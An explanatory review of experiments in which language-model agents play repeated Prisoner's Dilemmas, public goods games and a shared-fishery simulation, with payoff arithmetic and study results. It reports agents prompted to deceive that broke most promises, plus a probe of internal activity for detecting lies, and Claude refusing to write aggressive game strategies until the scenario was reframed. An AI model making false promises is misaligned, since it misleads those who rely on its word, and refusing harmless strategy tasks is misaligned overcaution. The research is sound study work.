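# Experiments with language-model agents in social dilemmas, open-source games and mechanisms

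## The games and how a language model is made to play them

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting in its own interest, whatever it expects the others to do, yet all players do better if they all cooperate. Economists and psychologists have run such games with people since the 1950s. Since 2023, researchers have also run them with language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give the model the rules, a goal and the history of the game as text, and treat its reply as a move. A model that plays this way is called a language-model agent.

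Researchers study how agents play these games partly for practical reasons. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, notes that shopping assistants already buy things for their users and that marketplaces are emerging where agents trade on both sides. In a small game with known payoffs, a researcher can work out beforehand what a self-interested player should do and compare that with what the agent did.

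The experiments now cover repeated two-player dilemmas, shared resources, and auctions and matching procedures. Some of these auctions and procedures are strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by reporting untruthfully, whatever the others do. Other experiments use games in which players submit programs that read each other's code. Theorists look for a program equilibrium in these games, which is a set of programs such that no player gains by replacing only its own. Much of this work builds on one very small game.

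### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in early 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). The familiar story came from Albert Tucker: a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each of them leniency for confessing. Most experiments with language models drop the story and keep only the points. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

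| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player either cooperates, giving up one point so that the other player gains two, or defects, keeping the point. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players reason this way, they both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

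Theorists write T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (3 in this table), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P for the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the exact numbers matter less than their order. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used the older set 5, 3, 1, 0 in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, while *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 4, 3, 1, 0.

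A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of the single-round game, even though both players would get more from mutual cooperation.

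### Why repetition can rescue cooperation

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish what the other did before. But if both know the number of rounds, backward induction implies that they defect in every round. Both defect in the last round because no later round remains in which to reward or punish them. What they do in the second-to-last round therefore cannot affect the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

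The argument needs a known last round. Suppose instead that after every round there is a fixed chance δ, the continuation probability, that another round follows. Suppose also that both players use a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for the rest of the game. From any given round, the expected number of rounds still to come, counting the present one, is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ). A player who keeps cooperating expects R in each of them. A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperation pays if

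R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying by (1−δ) gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is (3−2)/(3−1) = 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, well above it. A game then lasts five rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns an average of 10 points. Defecting from the start earns an average of 7, with 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the four expected rounds after it. The 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs also give a threshold of 1/2, and the 4, 3, 1, 0 payoffs give 1/3.

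Permanent defection by both players also remains an equilibrium, however high δ is. If the other player defects in every round regardless, cooperating once earns a player one point less and changes nothing in later rounds. There are many more equilibria between permanent defection and full cooperation, with any share of cooperative rounds. Cooperation is therefore possible among self-interested players who meet repeatedly, but we can't predict from theory which equilibrium a particular pair will reach, which is one reason to run experiments.

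The method goes back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated game and played every program against every other. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, won. It also won a second tournament, against entrants who had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving at once, and being easy for other players to understand. Its success still depended on the other entrants, since no strategy is best against every set of opponents. Singh (2025) used the same format in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entering language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies.

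### Larger groups and changing populations

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In *CoopEval*'s version, each of three players has one point and either keeps it or puts it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed point returns only half a point to the player who gave it.

| Other players who contribute | You contribute | You keep your point |
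|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

In every row, a player earns 0.5 more by keeping the point, but three contributors earn 1.5 each while three free-riders earn only 1 each. A common fishery poses a similar conflict, except that players take from a shared stock instead of adding to it.

Some studies also examine what would happen if agents that earn more became more common, for instance because users copied whatever worked for others. Replicator dynamics models this kind of selection in steps. At each step, strategies that earn more than the population average gain share, and those that earn less lose it. Suppose half the players in a population always cooperate, half always defect, and they meet at random for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperators average 1 point, defectors 2, and the population 1.5. In the simplest version of the rule, each strategy's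 share is multiplied by the ratio of its payoff to the population average. The cooperators' share therefore falls from 50% to 50% × 1/1.5, or about 33%, in one step, and keeps falling in later steps.

Repetition can reverse this result. If grim-trigger players replace the cooperators and each pair plays repeatedly with δ = 0.8, grim trigger averages 7 points and permanent defection 6, so the grim-trigger share rises to about 54%. It would shrink if it had started below a quarter of the population, because grim-trigger players would then meet each other too rarely. Tewolde and colleagues apply a more gradual version of the rule to six language models, starting from equal shares and running 1,000 steps. The models' shares change during the run, but the models don't learn.

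### From a payoff table to a prompt

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later experiments followed, using OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long since superseded. The researchers put the payoff table into sentences, added the history of play, and asked the model to choose an option. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so after each round their program added both players' moves and scores to the text and sent all of it again for the next round. Each game had ten rounds. The model answered with a single token, the unit of text (often a word or part of one) that it produces at each step.

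Later designs use the same template with different details. Agents in *CoopEval* read the instruction "Your objective is to maximize your total points", the points for each pair of moves, the chance of another round (80%), and a log of at most the last three rounds. They must end their reply with a percentage for each action, in a fixed format. A program then draws the move according to those percentages, because language models are poor at randomising by themselves.

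Models have presumably seen the Prisoner's Dilemma many times in their training text, so researchers hide its name. Akata and colleagues label the actions F and J, Affonso draws from six pairs of letters and shuffles their order, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses blue and yellow. Models can still recognise the game. In a sample reply that Tewolde and colleagues print, Gemini 3 Flash is given only "A0" and "A1" as action names, yet it identifies the game as a classic Prisoner's Dilemma and works out that A1 dominates.

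A model's moves could also come from confusion about the game rather than from a strategy. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested for this by asking Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 about the rules, past moves and running totals. The models answered most questions correctly 80 to 100% of the time. Llama 2 did much worse on the totals with an earlier prompt that required it to add up the points itself.

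Replies also vary between runs, so researchers repeat games, but the number of runs differs widely between studies. Fontana and colleagues played every 100-round match 100 times. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination three times and rely on aggregates, and in Affonso's study, the newest models played each match once. Results for single pairings in the last two studies deserve little weight.

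The length of the game also affects how to interpret cooperation. Affonso's agents know they will play ten rounds, so backward induction implies defection in every round, and any cooperation departs from that. In *CoopEval*, the same cooperative move can be part of an equilibrium.

### Copies, other models and fixed programs

An agent's opponent can be a copy of itself, a different model, or a simple program such as tit-for-tat. Copies are convenient, but their results are easy to misread. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests five models in a group game with a threshold. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with a probability that the researchers vary. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, almost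 always by contributing exactly 2 each per round. When the risk is high, an agent that weighed it would play the same way as an agent that always contributed an equal share, so success in those games isn't enough to show skilled cooperation.

Partners that follow a fixed program can separate the two. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted partners and computed the best reply to them. The models matched it exactly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best reply happened to be the equal split. Scripts never respond as another agent might, so some studies also pair different models with one another.

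### What the stated goal does to a result

A payoff table describes a dilemma only for a player who cares only about the points in it, so Tewolde and colleagues give their agents a selfish goal. Without one, a model may cooperate simply because it treats cooperation as what a helpful participant would do.

Huynh and colleagues measured how much this matters by setting the risk of catastrophe to zero, so that every contribution was pure waste. Their original prompt spoke of a "climate account" and a target that the group "must" reach, and stated no goal for the player. A second version used neutral words. A third kept the neutral words and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The average contributions, out of 40 units, were:

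| Model | Original wording | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Removing the moral language had little effect. Stating the goal nearly eliminated wasted contributions at zero risk for Claude and Gemini and sharply reduced them for Qwen, while Grok kept contributing. Even with the goal stated, most models did not choose contributions by expected payoff. At a 10% risk, an agent that keeps everything ends with 36 units on average and one that contributes its fair share ends with 20, yet Claude still contributed 19.8 units and Gemini 20.2. Extreme caution could explain those contributions, but not the ones at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues tested only one phrasing of the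 goal and no version that asked agents to serve the group, so the effect may come partly from stating any goal.

An agent instructed to maximise its own points is following that instruction when it defects in a single-round game, so its defection is poor evidence of a selfish character. Cooperation under the same instruction in a repeated game is more informative, because it suggests that the agent expected cooperation to earn it more points. Results are better evidence of a model's defaults when the prompt leaves the goal open, as in the sample prompt that Affonso prints. Cooperation rates in that study ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the two models did not face the same set of opponents.

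The same kind of game can test different things depending on the instructions. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tells agents to maximise the group's total revenue, and the sender loses nothing by sharing information, so an agent that withholds it is failing to carry out its task. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave copies of the model Kimi K2 three different goals: maximise your payoff, do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, or do so using deception where it helps. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* describes the agent as a human "with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", so the game tests how well a model imitates people.

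## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

### The first experiments

Akata and colleagues released their study in 2023 and published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They paired GPT models with one another and also matched GPT-4 with simple programs. One program defected in the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the defection. The result stayed the same when the researchers reordered the options, relabelled them, or replaced points with dollars or coins.

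The researchers called this behaviour unforgiving, but defecting every time also earns the most for a player who knows that the game has ten rounds and that the partner will cooperate whatever happens. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3. GPT-4's refusal to cooperate depended partly on what the prompt implied about the first defection.

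Fontana and colleagues played much longer games in 2024, with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Their opponents ignored the model's moves and cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100%. The three models responded differently:

- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every opponent that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds with one that never did.
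- Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time. Its cooperation then rose steeply, with the turning point at opponents that cooperated 60 to 70% of the time.
- GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and did not reach full cooperation even with one that always cooperated.

A random opponent doesn't respond to the model's moves, so defecting in every round earns the most. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time earns an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 points per round, while cooperating earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. By that standard, Llama 3 played best. But this design doesn't test whether a model would build cooperation with a partner that responds to its moves.

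### Tournaments with an uncertain end

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested models against opponents that mostly responded to the other player's moves. The 24 players were two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and two language models. Everyone played everyone else, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round and lasted at most 30 rounds. The prompt gave the models the ending probability, the history with the current opponent and the goal of maximising their total score.

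Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, the researchers divided each strategy's average score per move by the average across strategies, squared the result, and multiplied the strategy's number of copies by it. They then rounded the numbers of copies and brought the population back to 24. A strategy that scored 20% above average would grow by a factor of 1.44 before rounding.

The continuation threshold for these payoffs is one half, so ending chances of 10% and 25% can sustain cooperation and 75% cannot. The table shows how often the models cooperated:

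| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Google model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When matches were likely to end after one round, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever. Selection had eliminated GPT-4o mini by the third phase. Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, and the other eight survivors were copies of a tit-for-tat variant that opens with a defection. With almost no one left to exploit, the survivors earned about 1 point per round from one another, whereas cooperators would have earned 3.

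GPT-4o mini's cooperation did not hurt it in longer matches. When each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. A hand-written program did best, reaching seven copies. It estimated which of four simple strategies its opponent was playing and chose the best reply to the most likely one.

Each tournament was run only once, and the selection rule was coarse. A strategy with two copies needed to score about 12% above average to round up to a third. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, the population did not change, but the strategies may still have scored differently.

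A last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. It began with four copies each of the three models, the program that estimated its opponent's strategy, and a random player, and matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The next table shows how often each model cooperated, depending on what had happened in the previous round:

| Previous round | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
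|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Only the opponent defected | 62.6% | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| Only the model defected | 64.7% | 32.3% | 15.9% |
| Both defected | 39.7% | 16.3% | 15.1% |

The models hardly differed until a player defected. After that, Claude returned to cooperating most readily and Gemini least readily. In this one run, Gemini finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three, so Claude did better than the less forgiving GPT-4o mini.

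Singh's tournament against 240 classical strategies also found that language models were competitive with the best strategies, including in games with a 5% chance of ending after each round. The paper contradicts itself about how quickly the models adapt when an opponent changes strategy, so its more detailed results deserve little weight.

### What the written rationales add

Payne and Alloui-Cros asked the models to write a short rationale before each move and collected nearly 32,000 rationales. Two language models then labelled a random tenth. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, 146 of 148 Gemini rationales mentioned how long the game might last, compared with 3 of 10 from GPT-4o mini. Models that mentioned the short horizon did not always defect. In one rationale, GPT-4o mini cited the 75% chance and then wrote, "I will continue to cooperate, as this could foster trust".

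Only one of those 146 Gemini rationales led to cooperation, and in it Gemini miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, the expected length is 1/0.75, or about 1.3 rounds. Cooperating would have made sense in a four-round match. Payne and Alloui-Cros take cases like this as evidence that the model reaches its decision by writing the rationale, rather than writing it afterwards to justify the decision.

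The mistake fits that reading, and a rationale that comes before a move can influence that move. But the evidence is correlational, and the same underlying tendency could produce both a cooperative rationale and a cooperative move. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change or remove the rationales and see whether the moves change, as a 2026 study of memory did.

### Strategies written in advance

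In all these experiments, the model chose one move at a time. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to write a complete strategy before the match. One advantage is that people can read and test the strategy before anyone uses it. The researchers also cite evidence that models choosing move by move miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves.

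The researchers told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies in prose. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies, including Claude's, into Python programs, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. The researchers checked the programs, repaired obvious bugs and replaced programs they couldn't repair. For each model and prompt style, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies.

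The default prompt described the game directly. A second prompt asked the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it. A third began with a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and revealed the game only after the model had a plan. One of these situations originally concerned academics who could share or hide their findings, and Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. Claude stopped refusing when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

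The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds. With the default prompt and no random errors, they earned these average points per round:

| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| GPT-4o, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative | 1.41 | 2.99 |

Neutral strategies scored almost the same as cooperative ones. Both mostly opened with cooperation and then behaved much like tit-for-tat, so they stopped cooperating with opponents that defected. GPT-4o's aggressive programs exploited cooperative ones, earning 2.09 points to their 1.55, but two cooperative programs playing each other earned 3.00 each. Claude's aggressive programs gained almost nothing over their opponents.

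Aggressive programs could still outscore cooperative ones when most of the population was aggressive. A cooperative program joining a population of GPT-4o's aggressive programs would score 1.55 per round against them, while they scored 1.81 against each other.

Willis and colleagues tested this with a Moran process, a model of selection in a small population. Each of twelve players is assigned an attitude and plays all the others, drawing a new strategy of that attitude for every match. The simulation then copies one player, with probability proportional to its total points, and the copy replaces another player chosen at random. These steps repeat until every player has the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to the scores, an attitude's chance of taking over would be about equal to its starting share of the players, which is 33% for four players and 67% for eight.

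The researchers ran the process 100 times for each setting. They also repeated it with a 10% chance that a player's move would flip to the opposite one. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over:

| Model and prompt | Aggressive players at start | No errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 4 of 12 | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, default | 8 of 12 | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 4 of 12 | 19% | 28% |
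| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 8 of 12 | 49% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4 of 12 | 4% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 8 of 12 | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 4 of 12 | 16% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 8 of 12 | 50% | 60% |

Without errors, selection usually worked against aggression. The exception was GPT-4o with the default prompt and an aggressive majority, where aggression took over about as often as chance would predict. Errors helped aggression in seven of the eight settings, though some of the changes are too small to mean much with 100 runs. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide aggression, because a player can no longer be sure a defection was deliberate.

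Errors also damaged cooperation among cooperative strategies. Claude's cooperative programs earned 2.99 points per round from one another without errors and 2.07 with them. The errors alone can't explain a fall of that size. If two players always tried to cooperate and each move flipped 10% of the time, each would earn

0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89.

Most of the loss must therefore have come from how the programs responded to errors. GPT-4o's cooperative programs lost less, with their score falling from 3.00 to 2.62. Claude's programs did better, scoring 2.51, when the prompt began with a realistic situation.

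### Longer histories

An agent's response to a defection may also depend on how long the defection stays in its prompt. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 stopped cooperating within five to ten rounds against an opponent that always defected. When the prompt contained the whole history, it gradually resumed cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50, but it kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds.

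Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, studied the opposite effect, in which a longer history reduces cooperation. They paired copies of seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, in games of up to 500 rounds. The agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. The researchers varied how many past rounds they could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation rates were:

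| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four other models | 36.0–54.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without any history, an agent can't reward or punish its partner, and most models cooperated about half the time or less. When shown a single past round, every model cooperated at least 99% of the time. Longer histories reduced cooperation only in GPT-OSS-20B and, more mildly, Mistral-7B, while the other five models cooperated almost every time at every history length from 1 to 80. Liu and colleagues report a decline in 18 of their 28 combinations of model and game, but most of those declines were in the three other games they tested.

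Where cooperation did fall, the content of the history mattered more than its length. In a related game about trust, the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way.

They also tested the models without written reasoning, which the tournament study did not do. With 80 rounds of history, Mistral-7B returned to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it gave only its move. GPT-OSS-20B's average payoff barely changed and stayed close to the payoff for mutual defection. Written reasoning can therefore affect the moves, but it explains only one of the two declines in this game.

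In another test, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on reasoning that emphasised long-term benefits, taken from a public goods game. The model's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 80 rounds of history rose from 85.3% to 100%. They chose the training examples for their style of reasoning, not for the final move, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate.

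### How one defection spreads

Gemma-3-12B cooperated perfectly in those games whenever it could see any history. It did much worse in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), which tested only this model. In this study, each intended move had a 10% chance of flipping, and the prompt included a warning that players sometimes act by mistake. The agents were told that each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another, but every game lasted 30 rounds. In half of the games, each agent could send its partner one non-binding sentence per round, and in the other half they could not communicate.

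In one silent game, two agents told only to maximise their own payoff cooperated until round 6, when one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy". The two then began to copy each other's previous moves, but they were out of step, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

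A constructed example with two tit-for-tat players shows how this happens. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Both open with cooperation |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | A tests B |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | A copies B's cooperation while B copies A's defection |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | Each copies again, so the roles swap |
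| 5 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | A means to cooperate, but an error flips its move |
| 6 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Each copies the other's defection |

Without the error in round 5, the players would have kept taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points per round instead of 3. The error turns this alternation into mutual defection. If A alone then cooperated, B would copy that move one round later while A copied B's defection, and the alternation would resume. Steady cooperation returns only if both players cooperate in the same round. With occasional errors, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes in the long run, for an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points.

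A message can help them choose the same round. Suppose A writes after round 6 that it wants to cooperate from now on, and B believes it. Both cooperate in round 7, and copying keeps the cooperation going until the next error. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe something similar in a game with messages. Both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. Cooperation then mostly held until the end.

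Across all the games, the chance that an agent of this kind would return to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them. Even with messages, most mutual defections led to another defection. Comparison with Liu and colleagues' results also suggests that errors and a shorter expected game make cooperation more fragile, although the two studies also used different prompts.

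Messages help only if they are informative. Agents without special instructions broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate. Agents whose prompt allowed them to mislead the opponent broke 84% of theirs, and their messages were almost useless for predicting their next move. Lying did not benefit them for long in this game, because the partner could stop cooperating. When the researchers used the average payoffs in replicator dynamics, the deceptive agents died out if messages were possible. Without messages, a population of only deceptive agents resisted the other types in 26% of simulations based on resampled games.

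Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for signs of lying inside the model. The deceptive agents' private reasoning gave no usable sign that a promise was false, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity perfectly separated false promises from sincere ones broken by an error. However, the researchers recorded this activity at the point where the model outputs its intended move, and the two groups differ in exactly that move. The classifier may therefore have detected the choice to defect rather than an intention to deceive.

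### Who defects first, forgives and exploits

In most of these games, agents rarely defected first. Llama 2 and Llama 3 seldom did so in the games of Fontana and colleagues, while GPT-3.5 did so more often. When matches had a 10% or 25% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated again after mutual cooperation about 98% of the time or more. The exceptions were caused by an instruction to be aggressive, a match likely to end at once, or a deliberate test of the partner.

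Even a small chance of defection in each round adds up over a long game. If two agents each continue cooperating with probability 99.2% in each round, the chance that at least one of them defects within 20 rounds is 1 − 0.992⁴⁰, or about 27%. The rest of the game then depends heavily on how the agents respond to that defection.

The models differed most in how readily they forgave a defection. GPT-4 never forgave even a single defection in its original ten-round games. In the tournament with three companies' models, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 9% of the time after an opponent defected against it, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 63% of the time. The same model's forgiveness also varied between settings. GPT-4o mini cooperated after 47% of defections in that tournament, but after only 16% when it played among the hand-written strategies with the same chance of the game ending. GPT-4 became more forgiving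 when it was told that its partner could make mistakes, and Gemma-3-12B did when it could exchange messages.

Exploitation is harder to measure. An agent that cooperates with a partner who has never defected may be declining to exploit that partner, or it may be avoiding retaliation. An unconditional cooperator and a grim-trigger player behave identically until someone defects. Llama 3's near-perfect cooperation with a partner that always cooperated is therefore weak evidence of restraint, especially since the model mostly defected against partners that cooperated 90% of the time.

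Defecting again after a successful defection is ambiguous too. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat it as a sign of exploitation, but an agent also has a reason to do it if it expects a tit-for-tat partner to retaliate in the next round. Gemini defected again 84% of the time in the tournament with three companies' models.

Clearer evidence comes from cases where the partner was unlikely to retaliate. GPT-4 defected in every round once it had information that its partner would cooperate regardless. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time when a match would probably end after one round, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and lost.

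A stronger test would use a partner that keeps cooperating after several defections, in a game without a known last round. Affonso's 2026 study includes an unconditional cooperator among its 13 fixed opponents, but its games have a known last round.

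## A shared fishery: sustaining a common resource

Taking too much from a shared fishery leaves less to catch later, whereas defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't change the payoffs in the next round. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation of the fishery problem called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which several later studies have reused or adapted.

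### How the simulation works

Five agents, usually copies of one model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. A game lasts at most twelve months, and each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch, and the program carries out all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish at random until none are left.
2. A moderator announces how much each agent caught.
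3. The agents talk in a group chat, and each writes down what it wants to remember for its planning.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. The prompt tells each agent that it earns $1,000 per ton and should maximise its income over many months. It doesn't name a final month, so agents can't use backward induction. Piatti and colleagues also wrote two other versions with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a common pasture and one about factories on a river.

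From a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons every month for ever, because the other 50 double back to 100. The next table shows what happens if some agents take more than 10 tons:

| Catches in month 1 | Tons left | Stock in month 2 | Largest catch that keeps this stock steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 | 50 | 100 | 50 (10 each) |
| Four take 10, one takes 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 (6 each) |
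| All five take 20 | 0 | Collapse | None |

In the second case, the group can refill the lake in one month only if it leaves 50 of the 60 tons, which allows a catch of 2 tons each. Over the two months, the agent that overfished gets 32 tons and the others get 12 each. If all five had kept to 10 tons a month, each would have had 20.

### Why restraint is harder in a group

A patient selfish agent has no reason to empty the lake. If the other four take 10 tons each, it can take the remaining 60 and end the game, or take 10 a month and have 120 after a year. A group that reaches month twelve may therefore have acted from foresight alone, without concern for others.

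Each agent is tempted to take slightly too much. Suppose one agent takes 11 tons and the other four take 10 each. The lake then recovers to only 98 tons, and the group must cut its next catch from 50 tons to 48 to refill it. If the five agents share this cut equally, each loses 0.4 tons. The agent that took the extra ton still gains 0.6 tons overall, but the group loses 1 ton.

With *n* agents, the same reasoning gives a private gain of 1 − 2/*n* tons, which grows with the size of the group. In a group of two, an agent would gain nothing from an extra ton, because it would bear half of the two-ton cut.

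Punishment is also harder to target than in a two-player game. A tit-for-tat player can punish only the partner who defected, but an agent that responds to overfishing by fishing more hurts everyone. In GovSim, agents can object in the group chat, but they can't fine or exclude anyone.

### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model. Only five models ever reached month twelve, and the table shows how often they did:

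| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The other models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and all the Llama models, mostly collapsed the resource in the first month. All of these models are now long out of date.

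The differences between the columns are hard to explain by how cooperative the models were. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery every time but lost the pasture after two months, although the two games are mathematically identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the models have to track only one quantity, while in the pasture they have to track both sheep and grass.

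Agents also fish before they first talk, so a group that empties the lake in month one never had a chance to negotiate. Its failure mostly reflects what each agent understood on its own. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues asked single agents how much they would catch, and even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

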